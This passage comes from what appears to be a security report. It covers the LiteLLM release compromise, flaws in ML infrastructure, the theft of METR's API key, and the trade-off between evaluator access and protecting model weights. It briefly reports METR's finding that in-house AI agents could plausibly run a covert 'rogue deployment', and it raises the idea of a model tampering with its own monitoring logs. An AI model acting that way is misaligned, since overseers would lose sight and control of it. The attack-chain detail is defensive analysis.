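LiteLLM's own breach in October 2026 began with a leaked key to a different product, the company's Agent Platform, an experimental system for running AI agents. Jensen and Wang (2026) explain in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that someone at the company accidentally published the platform's master key on 27 May. Staff soon noticed, removed the key from view and listed it among the credentials to cancel, but never cancelled it. An attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days after the leak.

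The agents on this experimental platform wrote code and proposed changes on GitHub, using a token someone had given them from the account that owned LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. Anyone who broke into the platform therefore had more power over the company's code than almost any employee. The attacker used the token to collect two engineers' tokens and credentials for other internal systems, where they seem to have been mainly interested in keys to AI models.

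On 21 October the attacker tried to make LiteLLM's release system fetch a malicious copy of the software. The first attempt failed because the change needed approval from people whose accounts the attacker didn't control. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the approval requirement.

Normally, a release also needed approval from a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. A few days earlier, the company had relaxed this rule to publish fixes faster, allowing any two engineers to approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one to start the release and the other to approve it. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token could have removed the office-device rule anyway. The rule might still have helped, because removing it would have been more noticeable.

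An outside researcher reported the false version 26 minutes after it appeared, according to The Hacker News. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00 UTC, more than 50 minutes later, and PyPI, the Python package index, blocked the version at 13:23. Removing the Docker copies took another hour, partly because the company had to wake the people who could do it.

The false version stole credentials from the machines that installed it. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, and within about four and a half hours thieves were testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could use (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). There were probably far fewer than 49,000 victims, since automated systems download the same package repeatedly. By late October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

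This was LiteLLM's second compromise of the year, after the one in March that began with Trivy. The company had tightened its pipeline in between, but an owner's token can undo those changes. Two security hygiene failures, the live key and the owner's token, made this attack possible, and a competent reviewer would have objected to both long before October.

### Flaws in software that tracks and runs models

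Programs that store or run models may hold the weights themselves, while gateways and evaluation platforms hold keys. MLflow, a free program for recording experiments and storing models, had a flaw in 2023 that could let an outsider read files on its server if the owner hadn't restricted who could connect. A flaw in vLLM, which loads a model and uses it to answer requests, received the highest possible severity score in a 2025 advisory, but it affected only installations that used a particular optional component.

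Langfuse, which logs conversations with AI applications, had a milder flaw the same year. A logged-in user could find the names and email addresses of people at another organisation on the same server, but not their conversations.

Advisories show that flaws existed, but most give little information about whether anyone exploited them. Ray, which spreads AI work over many machines, is an exception. In 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been taking over exposed Ray servers for months. Ray's maker, Anyscale, disputed that the software was at fault, because it had designed Ray for use inside a trusted network. The standard installation of Opik is also meant for a trusted network. According to Brinsa, its login is turned off, so anyone who can reach it is treated as an authorised user.

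This design is reasonable for a researcher's own machine but dangerous for a shared server. It also means patching alone won't be enough, because a company has to know where each copy is running and who can connect to it. The largest AI companies probably run their strongest models on their own software in better protected networks, so the public flaws are better evidence of the risk to smaller companies and side projects than of the risk to the most valuable weights.

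### Outside evaluators

Independent evaluators now see much of what AI companies keep from the public. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that METR staff used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and received confidential information about how the companies used them. An attacker who breached METR might therefore learn about four rival companies at once, much as one who breaches a security vendor can reach many of its customers.

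METR (2026) disclosed two incidents that it regards as near-misses. In March, thieves stole an API key for public models. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to get internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR investigated with outside consultants and believes that nobody reached sensitive information.

The stolen key came from a personal cloud server where a researcher was running AI agents. The Stack reports that an app on the server, largely written by AI, let people in when its security check failed. The thieves used the key for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 in credits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. METR had free access to the models, so it didn't receive a large bill that could have alerted it to the theft. Its staff were also used to strange error messages,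 because they often run very large tests and try models early.

A month before the theft, METR (2026) described strict controls on its staff's computers, which could run only programs on an approved list. Those controls presumably didn't cover a personal server. Okta and CISA had the same problem when work secrets ended up in personal accounts.

If the key had given access to an unreleased model, the thieves could have collected three weeks of its answers, which would be useful for distillation, but they still wouldn't have had the weights. As at Comet and LiteLLM, they seem to have wanted to use AI models without paying, and a key is enough for that.

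### The case for access and the case against it

Safety work needs deep access because some problems can't be found from outside. After studying internal models, METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running without people's knowledge. Tests of public products could not have supported that conclusion. Inside a company, wider access also lets more researchers look for faults, including those who disagree with the team that built the model.

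*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argues that outsiders have good reason to doubt companies' assessments of themselves, and proposes four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, they could rule out any serious deception by the company. The third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible. Auditors at the higher levels would need to see much more, including model internals, training processes and records of the company's computing use.

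Outside auditors would also check a company's security. If a company refuses all outside access on security grounds, nobody outside can tell whether its weights are safe. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate models, so they have an interest in more auditing, while companies have an interest in less.

The case for restricting access is that every person or tool with access gives a thief another way in. As the earlier example showed, a company can buy five useful monitoring tools and end up with a higher risk of theft. An evaluator may also have far less money for security than the company it examines. Restricting access to a few employees would be the simplest protection and would require no new equipment.

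It would have other drawbacks. A small group can overlook faults for years, and nobody else would be able to notice them. Researchers who can't get what they need through an approved system may also set up their own, and a forgotten personal server is more dangerous than a well-run shared one.

The two sides are often arguing about different kinds of access. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model will help with a cyberattack needs the model's answers, perhaps with some safeguards turned off, but not a copy of the weights. A company can resolve much of the dispute by granting each kind of access separately, though not for interpretability work or tests that retrain a model, because these do involve the weights.

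### Designs that ease the conflict

Short-lived credentials would have made a clear difference in the 2026 incidents. If LiteLLM's master key had lasted only a day, it would have expired 135 days before the attacker used it. Expiry also works when staff forget to cancel a key, as happened here. It helps less against an attacker who controls the program that requests new credentials, as in the TanStack attack.

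LiteLLM has since stopped signing its releases with a stored key, which a thief could steal. But in October the company's own pipeline signed the malicious version, and the new method alone would not have prevented that.

A daily cap on use limits losses while a stolen key still works. Thieves used about $29,000 of METR's credits a day. With a cap of $2,000 a day, three weeks of theft would have come to $42,000, and METR's own tests would have started failing, which might have revealed the theft much sooner. Someone would have to raise the cap for a few days at a time when evaluators run large tests. A cap is more important for free keys than for paid ones, because free keys produce no bill that could reveal the theft.

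Storing data separately limits what one break-in can expose. METR lets its researchers read transcripts only from the models they are authorised to use, so a break-in to one researcher's account shouldn't expose every company's secrets. LiteLLM could have given its agents an account limited to proposing changes to a few repositories. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked improved methods for setting AI agents' permissions as the third most important area of work, one place above confidential computing. The paper discloses that one of its authors co-founded a company that sells oversight tools for agents.

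Logs also need protection from the people and programs whose actions they record. The Hacker News reports that LiteLLM's attacker deleted the records of two automated runs within minutes on 10 October and deleted more after the false release. Schulte did much the same at the CIA. The remedy is to copy each entry immediately to a separate system where the tool's administrators can add records but can't change or delete them. This separation would also help if an AI model interfered with the software that monitors it.

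Someone still has to monitor a protected log. The first deletions at LiteLLM came eleven days before the false release, and an alert for deleted records might have given the company time to shut the attacker out. A company also has to filter out secrets before it stores an entry in a permanent log, because nobody can remove them later, and revoke any that slip through.

These measures are all based on incidents, but the case for putting a narrow interface between people and the weights relies more on analogy and expert threat models. A researcher using such an interface sends a question or a small program to a protected system, which runs it beside the model and returns only the result. For example, an interpretability researcher might ask how strongly one part of the model responds to each of a thousand sentences and get back a thousand numbers. The researcher never receives the weights,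 and the egress limit can be strict because the results are small.

The system has to check the programs it receives, since a malicious one could hide pieces of the weights in its results. Some exploratory research would also be slower, because scientists often don't know what they are looking for until they see the raw data. A company could let a few people work directly inside the enclave and give everyone else the interface.

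Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for documents. A company could show the most sensitive ones to only part of an audit team, on its own premises, or have AI summarise material too sensitive to share. Financial auditors and companies considering a takeover already work under comparable restrictions.

An outside evaluator has to rely on an interface that the company runs. The company could answer the evaluator's questions with a safer model than the one its staff use, or leave something out of a summary, and the evaluator might not be able to tell. As a partial check, the evaluator could repeat some tests without warning, under supervision, on the machines that the company's own researchers use. This would require more access for a short time, but the evaluator could leave without any copies or a working key.
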